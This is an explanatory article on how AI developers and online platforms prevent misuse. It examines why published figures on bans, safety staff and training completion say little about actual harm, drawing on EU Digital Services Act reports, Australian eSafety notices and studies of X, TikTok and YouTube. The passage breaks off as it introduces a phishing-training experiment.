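# What safety staffing and report counts reveal about preventing AI misuse

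## How AI misuse is prevented and which numbers companies publish

AI misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm or break the law. Someone might ask a chatbot to write scam messages, plan an attack or produce sexual images of children. The term excludes cases where the system fails without anyone intending harm, such as when a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, try to prevent misuse with safeguards. They train their models to refuse some requests, run automated filters over conversations, employ people to check what the filters flag, and ban accounts.

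AI companies also publish numbers about this work. Anthropic, for example, reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Social networks and online shops publish similar figures, and EU law now requires all but the smaller ones to do so. Most readers want to know whether people are suffering less harm as a result, but a ban total doesn't measure that. The path of a single attempt at misuse shows why.

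### From the request to the harm

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for help planning an attack on a local politician. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what should happen next.

The model itself is the first safeguard. OpenAI trains it to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could help someone commit violence, while still answering historical or preventive questions. The user may get a refusal, or a general answer without the operational details. A user who disguises the purpose well enough may get real help. Neither Anthropic's transparency page nor OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* gives a figure for refusals.

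Meanwhile, automated systems scan the conversation. These include classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories such as "threat" or "harmless", and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Scanning is separate from refusal, so it can flag a request that the model refused or miss one that it answered. Other people can also send the company a notice, which is a report that something on the service is illegal or breaks its rules, but there is seldom anyone else in a private chat to send one.

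A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation alongside the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer study or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes all of the person's accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If the conversation points to an imminent and credible danger to other people, the company also tells the police. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, a clearing house run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Even after these steps, OpenAI may never learn whether an attack took place.

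One case went through nearly every step. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described it in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025 an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. Human reviewers examined it, and OpenAI banned it for breaking the usage policy. The company considered referring the account to the police but decided not to, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that eight months later, Canadian police alleged that the account's 18-year-old holder had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge. Once the name was public, OpenAI found that the same person had used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. O'Leary wrote that under the company's newer criteria it would have referred the first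 account to the police.

Neither description of the case establishes that ChatGPT helped with the attack, so the case does not simply show that a safeguard failed. A tally of bans for 2025 would count the banned account once, the same as a spammer's. No tally would include the decision not to call the police or the second account.

### Where on this path each number comes from

An input metric measures resources put in, such as staff, budget or hours of training. An activity metric measures work done, such as accounts banned, items removed or reports filed. An outcome metric measures the harm that occurs or is avoided. The table shows where the usual numbers fall on the path just described.

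| Step | Number taken there | Kind of metric |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses or answers | Refusals (seldom published) | Activity |
| Automated systems or other people raise a flag | Items detected, notices received | Activity |
| Staff review the flag | Reviewers, their languages and training | Input |
| Company restricts or bans the account | Bans, warnings, appeals, reversals | Activity |
| Company informs authorities | Reports filed | Activity |
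| Harm occurs or does not | Injuries, money lost, victims | Outcome |

Most of the numbers companies publish count the companies' own actions. This need not mean they are hiding anything, since companies routinely log what they do, while any harm usually happens elsewhere, to someone who may not know that a chatbot played a part.

### What a doubled count can mean

Two short formulas make the gap between activity and outcome exact. Let A be the number of acts of misuse that people attempt on a service in a given period. Let d be the share of those acts that the company detects, and r the number of records it makes for each act it detects. The published count C is then

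C = A × d × r

Now let s be the share of attempted acts that get through, in the sense that they end in harm, and let v be the average severity of the harm when they do. Total harm H is

H = A × s × v

Only A appears in both formulas. Dividing one by the other gives H/C = (s × v)/(d × r), so a count can stand in for harm only while that ratio stays constant. There is little reason to expect that, because OpenAI says it continuously revises its detection methods, review processes and escalation criteria, and each revision can change d, r or s.

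A company may detect an act too late to stop it, and an undetected act may still fail because the model refused, so s, the share of acts that get through, can differ from 1 − d, the share that go undetected. If g is the share of detected acts that get through and u is the share of undetected acts that do, then s = d × g + (1 − d) × u. Better detection lowers harm only if g is smaller than u, meaning that detecting an act makes it less likely to get through.

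In the first year of an invented example, people make 10,000 attempts to produce scam messages on a service. The company detects 20% of them and records one ban for each, so it publishes a count of 2,000. The example assumes that detection always comes in time (g = 0) and that half of the undetected attempts end with a victim losing money (u = 0.5), so s is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. With an average loss of $500, the harm comes to $2 million. The table gives three versions of the second year, and in each the company announces that bans have doubled.

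| Case | A | d | r | Count C | s | v | Harm H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 20% | 1 | 2,000 | 40% | $500 | $2.0 million |
| Second year, better detection | 10,000 | 40% | 1 | 4,000 | 30% | $500 | $1.5 million |
| Second year, more scammers | 20,000 | 20% | 1 | 4,000 | 40% | $500 | $4.0 million |
| Second year, new way of counting | 10,000 | 20% | 2 | 4,000 | 40% | $500 | $2.0 million |

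Someone who sees only the figure of 4,000 cannot tell which of three things happened that year. If detection improved, harm fell by a quarter. If the number of scammers doubled and the filters stayed the same, harm doubled. If the company only started logging two actions for each case, harm did not change.

The last row depends on an ordinary counting choice. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that when the company removes a piece of content and also closes the account behind it, it counts the two actions separately, so actions outnumber items. It also counts warnings to users as suspensions of service. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who takes the suspension figure as the number of suspended users will be wrong.

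Dividing a count by the number of users helps somewhat, because it removes the part of A that grows only because the service grows, but not changes in the share of users who attempt misuse. The formulas also make the published figures look more reliable than they are, because they assume that every record is correct. Real totals include mistaken bans, which raise the count without preventing any misuse.

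### Voluntary pages and enforceable notices

Anthropic's transparency page gives half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. It also gives the number of reports to NCMEC, split by how the company found the material, and links to separate documents on government requests for user data and on the threats it has investigated. OpenAI's content moderation page mostly describes methods. It lists the detection tools, the possible penalties and the way to appeal, but gives no totals. OpenAI publishes figures in separate reports, including one on government requests and one for the EU. Companies choose what to count on pages like these and how to define it, and they can stop publishing a figure that has become awkward.

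Under Australia's Online Safety Act, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, can require a provider to submit a single report or a series of them. These notices are enforceable through civil penalties, and eSafety can publish summaries of the answers, according to its *Responses to transparency notices*. eSafety has issued 27 notices for one-off reports and 8 for periodic reports since early 2022, according to its *Log 207 Document Set* (2026).

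In October 2025, eSafety sent four of the notices to providers of AI companions, chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that the regulator asked each provider how many safety staff it had on a given day, how many user reports it had confirmed as breaches of its rules, and what it did when someone typed a request for abuse material. Two of the four had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, which a company is unlikely to disclose voluntarily. One provider, Chub AI, withdrew from Australia.

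Most of these answers still describe inputs and activities. To gauge scale, eSafety had to go outside the companies and survey 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, of whom 8% had ever used an AI companion. That figure measures exposure rather than harm, but it does not depend on what providers chose to log.

### The EU's reporting duties

The largest set of compulsory figures comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires online services to publish data on their content moderation. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, services have had to report at least once a year since 17 February 2024. Each report must cover orders from national authorities, the company's moderation measures, the amount of content it removed, and the accuracy and error rate of its automated tools. Services that store users' content must also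 report the number of notices they received. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform, so a small chatbot company may not have to report.

The strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, which are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. They must report every six months and describe their moderation teams, including the moderators' qualifications and languages. Once a year, they must also assess the risks their services create and undergo an independent audit.

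Early DSA reports differed in format, categories and the months they covered. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which companies have had to use since 1 July 2025. The template has a quantitative part in eight sections and a qualitative part for written explanations, both in machine-readable files. Companies must publish within two months of the end of each reporting period. The first reports to use the template appeared in February 2026.

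Apart from a section that identifies the report, the quantitative part corresponds well to the path of a misuse attempt. The sections on orders, notices, the company's own moderation and complaints contain activity metrics. Another section covers moderation staff, which is an input, and another covers the accuracy of automated tools. The section on monthly users provides a denominator for turning counts into rates. No section measures outcomes. The yearly risk assessments come closer to doing so, but they are written analyses rather than a series of figures.

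The DSA's harmonised template for transparency reports shares its categories with the DSA Transparency Database, a public store of individual moderation decisions, so outsiders can check a company's totals against its own records. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the European Commission also welcomed that anyone can now compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, for instance on scams. That seems a weaker reason to like the template, because a platform that removes twice as many scams may have twice as many scams or filters that are twice as good. OpenAI cautions in its cover letter that its data may not be comparable with that of other services.

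### Chatbots in a system built for platforms

OpenAI and Anthropic both already file DSA reports. OpenAI's covers the whole of 2025 and five services, including ChatGPT, its search function and the video generator Sora. Anthropic's covers May to December 2025 and only some features of its chatbot service, Claude.ai. Anthropic writes in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the format is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai", and that the company filled in what it reasonably could.

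The complaint has some merit. Much of the template assumes a service where users post things that other people can see and object to, which mostly doesn't describe a conversation with a chatbot. Anthropic also points out that the training that teaches Claude to refuse harmful requests applies to parts of the service outside the DSA's scope. Anthropic describes that training in its overview, but the report's figures cover moderation of the features within scope. Anthropic's EU figures and the worldwide ban total on its own page therefore measure different things and need not match.

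*Between Search and Platform* (2026), a legal analysis of ChatGPT's position under the DSA, argues that the service blurs the traditional boundary between search engines and online platforms. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts partly by searching the web, which makes it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* gives ChatGPT 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, a figure that OpenAI supplied.

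The added duties apply from January 2027, but it is unsettled how much of ChatGPT they will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million figure counts users of the search function, who are only some of the chatbot's users, and that the decision does not appear to separate search from chat. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. This matters because someone planning an attack or writing scam messages may never trigger a web search.

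A more certain change is that ChatGPT's first report under the stricter rules must cover the people who moderate the service, including their qualifications and languages. A newly designated service has six months to publish this report, so ChatGPT's is due by the end of February 2027.

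## Safety staff numbers: how they are counted and whether they predict harm

Even a seemingly simple input metric like staff numbers depends on who is counted as safety staff, and that choice can make the same cut look small or drastic. X, formerly Twitter, cut its safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Australia's regulator, eSafety, later obtained the first specific figures on where X made those cuts.

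### One round of cuts, five percentages

eSafety used its legal powers to ask for staff numbers on two dates, the day before the takeover and the last day of May 2023. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) sets out the answers. "Trust and safety" is the industry's name for the work of keeping abuse off a service. The last row of the table adds the two kinds of moderator together.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
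|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers focused on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust-and-safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All moderators | 2,720 | 2,356 | −13% |

The size of X's cuts to moderation depends on whether contractors are counted. X cut the moderators it employed directly by more than half, but it kept 87% of its moderators overall, because contractors made up 96% of them before the takeover. Both figures are accurate, so a critic could cite the first and a defender the second. The regulator's press release, eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, gave the 52% fall in employed moderators but not the 12% fall in contractors. Percentages can also mislead when few people are involved. X's 100% cut to its trust-and-safety staff in Australia, for example,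 removed one person.

The published answers also don't make clear whether the worldwide count of 4,062 trust-and-safety staff includes the 2,720 moderators. The Asia-Pacific count cannot include the moderators there, because X reported 111 trust-and-safety staff and 2,053 moderators in that region. If the worldwide count also excludes moderators, the whole safety workforce shrank from 6,782 to 5,205, or by 23%. If it includes them, the number of safety staff who were not moderators fell from 1,342 to 493, or by 63%. eSafety also found that X had failed to comply with the notice, because several of its original answers were wrong, incomplete or irrelevant.

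The right percentage to use depends on the question. Contract moderators read flagged posts, so their number affects how fast X can review them. Engineers build and repair the filters that flag those posts. Losing four fifths of the engineers might change little at first, because existing filters keep running, but matter more later as abusive users learn to get around those filters.

### Moderators in the EU filings

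Very large platforms must now report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati in Denmark's research and digital affairs ministry, compares eight social networks' own filings for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Danish-speaking moderators, 2023 | Late 2025 | Late 2025, per million Danish users | EU languages covered, of 24 |
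|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 15 | 56 | 21 | 13 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 25 | 25 | 6 | 23 |
| YouTube | 18 | 24 | 3 | 23 |
| TikTok | 27 | 11 | 7 | 22 |
| Pinterest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| LinkedIn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Facebook and Instagram share a row because their owner, Meta, reports a single pool of moderators for both. Adding the 25 in Facebook's filing to the 25 in Instagram's counts the same people twice. The ratio of six moderators per million users also overstates staffing at both services, because each service's ratio divides the whole pool by that service's users alone.

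Languages cause a second kind of double counting. Some platforms list a moderator who speaks Danish, Swedish and English under all three, so adding up the rows would count ten such people as 30. Most filings also omit whether a moderator works full time or a few hours a month. Meta lists 2,961 Spanish speakers and 1,923 Portuguese speakers, but one person for Maltese, two for Latvian and three for Estonian. Portugal has about ten million people, so some of the Portuguese speakers may spend much of their time on posts from Brazil.

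TikTok's moderator counts by language can also mislead. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok's eight Croatian-language moderators also handled posts in Serbian, which is not an official EU language. In the first half of 2024, TikTok reduced its English, French and German moderators but added moderators with no assigned language. Someone reading only the counts by language would have seen cuts, although the total rose slightly, from 6,287 to 6,354.

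Companies also revise their counts. Meta first reported six Danish-speaking moderators for late 2023, then raised the figure to 25 in an updated version of the report. Under newer rules, platforms can list only moderators who have reached an upper-intermediate level in the language, so stricter counting could explain some declines since 2023. Snapchat's count rose from 15 to 56 under the same standard, which suggests that the new rule does not explain all the changes.

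Flawed user counts make it harder to compare services by staff per user. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports to follow the EU's common template. YouTube claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, probably because it counts accounts and one person can have several. In Denmark, its user count grew from 5.4 million to 8 million in two years. The number of Danish-speaking moderators at YouTube rose by a third over that time, but the number per million users fell.

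Even a perfect count of moderators would be a poor measure of how much a platform moderates. Pinterest covers the fewest languages of the eight platforms but has the highest rate of moderation decisions, about 355,000 per million EU users each month, compared with about 10,000 for YouTube, which covers 23 languages.

### TikTok's users per moderator

Social Media Today reports that TikTok listed 3,738 EU moderators for the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous half-year but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, its monthly users in the EU rose from 135.9 million in October 2023 to 178 million in late 2025. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) gives the latest figure. The most recent counts work out to about 50,600 monthly users per moderator.

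| Period | Monthly EU users | EU moderators | Users per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 135.9 million | 6,287 | about 21,600 |
| Second half of 2025 | 178 million | 3,674 | about 48,400 |
| First half of 2026 | 189 million | 3,738 | about 50,600 |

Each TikTok moderator now covers more than twice as many users as in 2023. The service's safeguards may have weakened, but this ratio can't establish that. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and software alone handled 94.1% of them. People therefore took part in roughly 6 million removals, or about nine a day for each moderator. If TikTok replaced half its moderators with filters that made the same decisions, users per moderator would double and nobody would be any less safe. The ratio would also stay the same if the filters got worse.

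Moderators get work when software can't classify a post with enough confidence, when someone sends a notice or when a user contests a removal, so their workload doesn't rise in fixed proportion to the number of users. The DSA forbids platforms from deciding complaints about removals by automated means alone. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati counts about 2.5 million complaints a month to TikTok in the EU in late 2025. That is about 680 a month for each of the 3,674 moderators of that period, in addition to any new posts they review. Some complaints need less attention than others, and TikTok may assign other staff to some of them. Still, cases per reviewer, together with how long people wait for a decision, would measure strain much better than users per moderator.

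### Hate speech on X after the cuts

A headcount would still be useful if it predicted harm. X looks like a good place to check, because it made large staff cuts and independent researchers were measuring hate speech on the platform.

In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) collected English-language posts containing words from a list of slurs, using randomly chosen five-minute intervals from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. Because a slur can appear in a post that condemns it, they used Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, to discard posts that were less likely to be hateful. They found 44 clearly harmful posts in a random sample of 100 before filtering, and 91 in a sample of 100 after. They also sampled posts with everyday words such as "thing" and "tell" to check whether people were simply posting more.

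The estimated weekly number of hateful posts rose from 2,179 before the purchase to 3,246 afterwards, an increase of about 50%, while posts in the comparison sample rose by 8%. Without the worst week, the increase in hateful posts was still 44%. Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, but likes per post rose only from 2.4 to 2.7, so most of the extra likes came from the larger number of posts.

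Hickey and colleagues, with good reason, do not attribute this increase to the staff cuts. Hate speech began to rise shortly before Musk took over, when he had not yet dismissed anyone. They suggest that users may have expected looser rules. After the takeover, X also brought back thousands of banned accounts, softened its penalties and lost much of its leadership, and the United States held midterm elections. In the harm formula, the returning accounts could have raised A, the number of attempts. Staff cuts could have lowered d, the share that X detected, and softer penalties could have raised s, the share that got through. A single total for hateful posts cannot separate these effects.

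Stray (2026) reports in *What Are the Politics of a Platform* that hate posting "collapsed in the summer of 2023". The data stop on 9 June, so they can show only the start of any such fall. But X still had its reduced staff on 31 May, and if too few moderators had been the main reason for the rise, a sharp drop within weeks would be hard to explain.

Stray also distinguishes how many hateful posts people write from how many of them other people see. After the takeover, X relied more on ranking software that shows such posts to fewer people. The analytics firm Sprinklr, using X's own list of slurs, found that in early 2023 toxic posts containing those words got a third as many views as non-toxic posts containing them. X has not released the viewing data that would show whether total exposure went up or down. A moderator count would not reflect this kind of change, because the ranking system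 works without moderators.

The stronger evidence about the cuts is how quickly X answered user reports, which is closer to a moderator's daily work. X told eSafety that its median time to answer a report of hateful conduct rose 20% for posts, from 10 to 12 hours, and 75% for direct messages, from 16 to 28 hours. X had automated tools to find hate in posts, but relied entirely on user reports for direct messages. The delay grew more for direct messages, as one would expect if moderators were in short supply. But the workload had also grown. In eSafety's figures for Australia, hate reports rose from about 3,100 a day before the takeover to about 3,800 after it. Slower answers may have left some victims exposed for longer, but X's medians do not show how many.

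### What research on police numbers can teach

Even without a change of owner, comparing staff numbers with harm can mislead, because harm also affects hiring. A company that discovers a wave of scams hires people to deal with it, so its staff and scam counts both rise, even if every new reviewer is preventing fraud. A company with little abuse may get by with a small team. Economists call this reverse causation, and they have spent decades on the same problem in studies of police, since cities with more crime tend to hire more officers.

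One way to avoid this problem is to study police deployed for reasons unrelated to local crime. In July 1994 terrorists bombed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, and the authorities stationed police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), compared car thefts on the guarded blocks with thefts elsewhere in the same neighbourhoods. Thefts were about 75% lower on the guarded blocks, but the researchers found no effect one or two blocks away. Car theft had not prompted the deployment, so reverse causation could not explain the difference.

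Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018), worked on a different problem, which was that the police counts themselves were wrong. Random counting errors do more than blur a result. They pull it towards zero. Suppose that 1% more officers changes crime by b%. Let P be the true yearly growth in a city's police force and e a random error in the record. An analyst who compares crime with the recorded growth will, on average, find not b but

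b × Var(P) / (Var(P) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies. If the errors vary as much as the real numbers do, the estimated effect is half the true one. Police forces usually grow or shrink by only a little from year to year, so quite ordinary mistakes can hide most of the effect.

Chalfin and McCrary had two counts of police officers for each city, from the FBI and the Census Bureau. If the errors in the two counts are unrelated, growth that appears in both is probably real, and the analyst can use one count to correct for errors in the other. Across 242 cities from 1960 to 2010, they estimated that 10% more officers went with 3.4% less violent crime and 1.7% less property crime. They dealt with reverse causation without a bombing or other natural experiment, by comparing the growth of forces in the same state and year, and argued that the remaining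 differences had little to do with crime. If cities were still hiring in response to crime, the true benefit of extra officers would be larger than the estimate.

Those policing percentages don't carry over to moderation, because patrols deter people who see them and hardly anyone knows how many moderators are on shift. But bad counts can hide an effect in moderation too. Meta revised its count of Danish speakers from six to 25, a far bigger error than most police records contain. A study comparing DSA moderator counts with hate speech could easily find no relationship even if moderators greatly reduced hate speech. The study would need a second, independent count, perhaps from payrolls or outsourcing contracts, and a change in staffing that was unrelated to abuse.

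### YouTube's experiment of 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the Covid-19 pandemic and let its software remove videos that a person would normally have checked first. The decision was unrelated to the amount of abuse on YouTube.

YouTube's video removals nearly doubled, from about 6.1 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.4 million in the second. Appeals also roughly doubled, from around 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube therefore restored about 160,000 videos in the second quarter, four times as many as in the first. The company explained in August 2020 that, with fewer reviewers, it had to risk removing either too little or too much, and that it had chosen to remove too much. It brought more reviewers back that autumn.

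An outsider would have concluded that YouTube's safety had got worse from its staff numbers, but better from its removals. The appeals suggest that losing reviewers lowered precision, the share of removals that were correct, because reviewers had been catching the software's mistakes before they reached users. It is hard to tell how much precision fell, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

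None of these figures measures how much harmful video people watched. The episode doesn't isolate the effect of staffing either, because YouTube lowered its threshold for removal at the same time and the lockdowns changed what people uploaded. Automated moderation has also improved greatly since 2020, so a company that lost its reviewers today might not see errors on that scale. The direction of the effect is still useful to know, because it shows that more staff can mean fewer removals and that every activity metric can rise while the number of reviewers falls.

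### What it means when a chatbot company has no safety staff

AI services depend on software for even more of their safeguards, because the model itself refuses some requests. In March 2026, eSafety published the answers to notices it had sent to four providers of companion chatbots. The answers allow a rare comparison of staff numbers with safeguards. The staff figures are for 30 September 2025. In the table, "testing" means trying to get a model to produce harmful material.

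| Provider | Safety staff | Directed users to help after prompts about self-harm | Tested every model it used | Reported child abuse material to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | Yes | Yes | In some cases |
| Chai | 6.5 | No | Yes | Did not say so |
| Chub AI | 0 | No | No | Yes, for images in prompts |
| Nomi | 0 | No | No | Did not say so |

Companies counted the people in the staff column differently. Character.AI's 37 people were 16 moderators (11 of them contractors), five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and 16 others. Chai's 6.5 included engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety, so none of those engineers would have met Character.AI's threshold. Nomi, which had seven employees, told eSafety that it dedicated nobody to safety but that staff did spend time on it. If each of the seven had spent a tenth of the week on safety,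 Nomi could have reported 0.7 full-time equivalents instead of zero.

Double counting and generous definitions can only raise a staff count, so a zero is in one respect the most trustworthy figure. The zeros for Nomi and Chub AI mean that no one at either company had users' safety as their main job. Without such a person, it is less clear who would read reports at the weekend or insist on delaying a launch. Of the four companies, only these two had not tested all their models. Neither checked prompts and outputs across every model it used.

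But the significance of a zero depends on the category. X reported no staff dedicated to hateful conduct before or after Musk's takeover, because a broader team handled the subject. The count stayed at zero while X cut hundreds of related jobs. Having no trust and safety staff at all is far more serious, but it doesn't predict which safeguards a company has. Chub AI, with no safety staff, said that it deleted the accounts of users whose prompts contained abuse images and reported the images to an authority. Chai had several safety staff and did not say that it reported any. Character.AI had the largest team of the three, but like the others it lacked robust age checks.

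The table can't separate the effect of staff from the effect of size because it covers only four companies and Character.AI is much the largest. eSafety's list of the improvements that followed its notices is more informative. Character.AI introduced age checks and removed the chat function for Australian users under 18, while Chai put its companions behind a subscription. None of the listed improvements was a hiring plan. Keeping children out of a chat can reduce their exposure at once without changing the number of staff.

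### What the largest AI developers must disclose

Neither Anthropic's transparency page nor OpenAI's page on content moderation gives the number of people who work on safeguards, so outsiders can't work out how many flagged conversations each OpenAI reviewer handles. Two companion apps with a handful of employees have had to disclose more about their safety staffing than OpenAI does on its page.

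ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine under the DSA. The law's duty to report on moderators is often described as covering both platforms and search engines, including in DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). If that reading is correct, ChatGPT's first report under the stricter rules must cover its moderators.

The law's wording is narrower. The second paragraph of Article 42, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires reports "published by providers of very large online platforms" to specify the "human resources" for content moderation, language by language. It does not mention search engines. The first paragraph, on how often reports are due, and the third, on user numbers in each country, cover very large search engines as well as platforms.

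The second paragraph omits search engines, but the paragraphs before and after it name them, so lawmakers probably left them out deliberately. Its content also supports this reading, because it covers staff who handle notices, priority reports from approved organisations and users' complaints. The DSA requires those procedures of services that host or publish users' material, but not of search engines. The fairly plain wording counts against the wider reading, and the argument for it is about what the law ought to require, namely that the strictest tier exists because of a service's reach, and that the public has as much reason to know who moderates ChatGPT as who moderates a social network of the same size.

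The common reporting template doesn't settle the matter. The European Commission labels the template's human resources part with Articles 42(2)(a) and 42(2)(b), which name only platforms. An implementing regulation can prescribe the form of a report that the law requires, but it cannot extend that requirement to companies the law leaves out.

On the legal text alone, OpenAI has a good case that it need not report how many people moderate ChatGPT. The general rules require it to describe the training and assistance it gives its moderators, but they don't require a headcount. That duty depends on how a service is classified. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms, so they plainly will have to report how many moderators they have for each relevant EU language.

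## Safety training: what completion figures measure

A headcount gives a moderator on their first day the same weight as one with five years' experience. The usual training figures are hours taught and the share of staff who finished a course. Both record only that training took place, so they don't show how skilled the staff are.

### What companies report and what the law asks for

The DSA requires companies to describe their moderator training in the written part of their reports, so each company decides how much detail to give. In its report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that the people who review violations are "trained on our Usage Policies". Internal experts regularly check the reviewers' work and give them more training where they find patterns of inaccuracy. The report contains no training hours, completion rates or test results. In its cover letter for 2025, OpenAI defines "measures" to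 include both moderator training and content restrictions, although only the restrictions act directly on misuse.

The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems, also covers training. Article 4 applies to companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them at work. It used to require them to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. Lawmakers changed the article in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the two texts and shows that organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The new wording took effect on 27 July,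 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The duty in Article 4 is still binding. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the learning platform AI Campus welcomed lawmakers' decision to keep it and called the change in wording pragmatic. There is a case for the softer wording, since an employer can't fully control what each person learns. But the old text at least set a level that staff should reach, while a company can now cite the courses it offered. Article 4 does not require anyone to publish hours, completion rates or test scores.

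### From a finished course to less harm

A completion rate measures only attendance. For a course on recognising scam messages to reduce harm, the reviewers who attend must also learn something they didn't know, decide real cases differently as a result, and so stop scams that would otherwise have reached a victim.

Raising the completion rate can make little difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose 95% of reviewers finish the course, 60% of those learn something new, and half of those then decide cases differently. The course has changed the work of 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 29% of reviewers. Raising completion to 100% would lift that share only to 30%. A better course, from which 80% learned something new, would lift it to 38% with completion still at 95%. Even then, the number of victims might not fall, because reviewers never see the scams that nobody flags.

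### Why companies count completions

Completions are easy to count, since training software can log who reached the last page. But Chen and Soltes (2018) argue in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* that companies rely on completion rates to show regulators that they have done the task. Hui Chen advised US prosecutors from 2015 to 2017 on whether companies' compliance programmes worked, and Eugene Soltes studies corporate misconduct at Harvard Business School. Companies commonly call a course effective if perhaps 90% or 95% of employees finish it, but that figure measures neither the quality of the course nor what anyone learned.

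Their main example is Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2012 over the bribery of an official. The bank had given him seven compliance training sessions and 35 reminders about that kind of conduct. Peterson said that in a telephone session an employee could give his name, get the credit and quietly hang up. Prosecutors did not charge the bank, and observers took that as approval of its approach to compliance.

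Peterson had an obvious motive to belittle the training, and his case can't show that it failed with other employees, because nobody sees the bribes they decided against. But if his account of the telephone sessions is right, someone can have an accurate completion record without having heard any of the training. Large totals don't solve this problem. Volkswagen had a "comprehensive" compliance programme and trained more than 185,000 employees, according to *Cadillac Compliance Breakdown*. Its engineers still installed devices to cheat emissions tests.

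Chen and Soltes recommend testing employees before and after a course, since a high score afterwards may reflect what they already knew. The company should then check whether trained people break the rules less often, after allowing for other differences between them and their colleagues.

Chen drafted a list of questions for prosecutors that the U.S. Department of Justice published in 2017. The current version, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), tells prosecutors to ask how a company measured whether its training worked, whether employees learned the subject, what happened to those who failed the test, and whether the training affected behaviour. The answers can influence the form of a settlement, the size of a penalty and the company's later obligations.

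These questions cover much more than completion, but they have limits as a source of public information. They arise in a criminal investigation and concern wrongdoing by a company's own people, whereas moderators try to catch wrongdoing by users. Soltes also saw companies treat the 2017 list as a manual and pick data that made them look good, though it was never meant as a checklist.

AI developers now have more reason to expect such scrutiny. In December 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026) announced guidance on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence". Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) explains that this is the department's name for advanced AI.

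### A phishing experiment with 19,789 employees

Some of the best evidence on whether workplace training changes behaviour comes from computer security. In phishing, attackers send deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or give away a password. An employer can send its staff harmless imitations and record who clicks.

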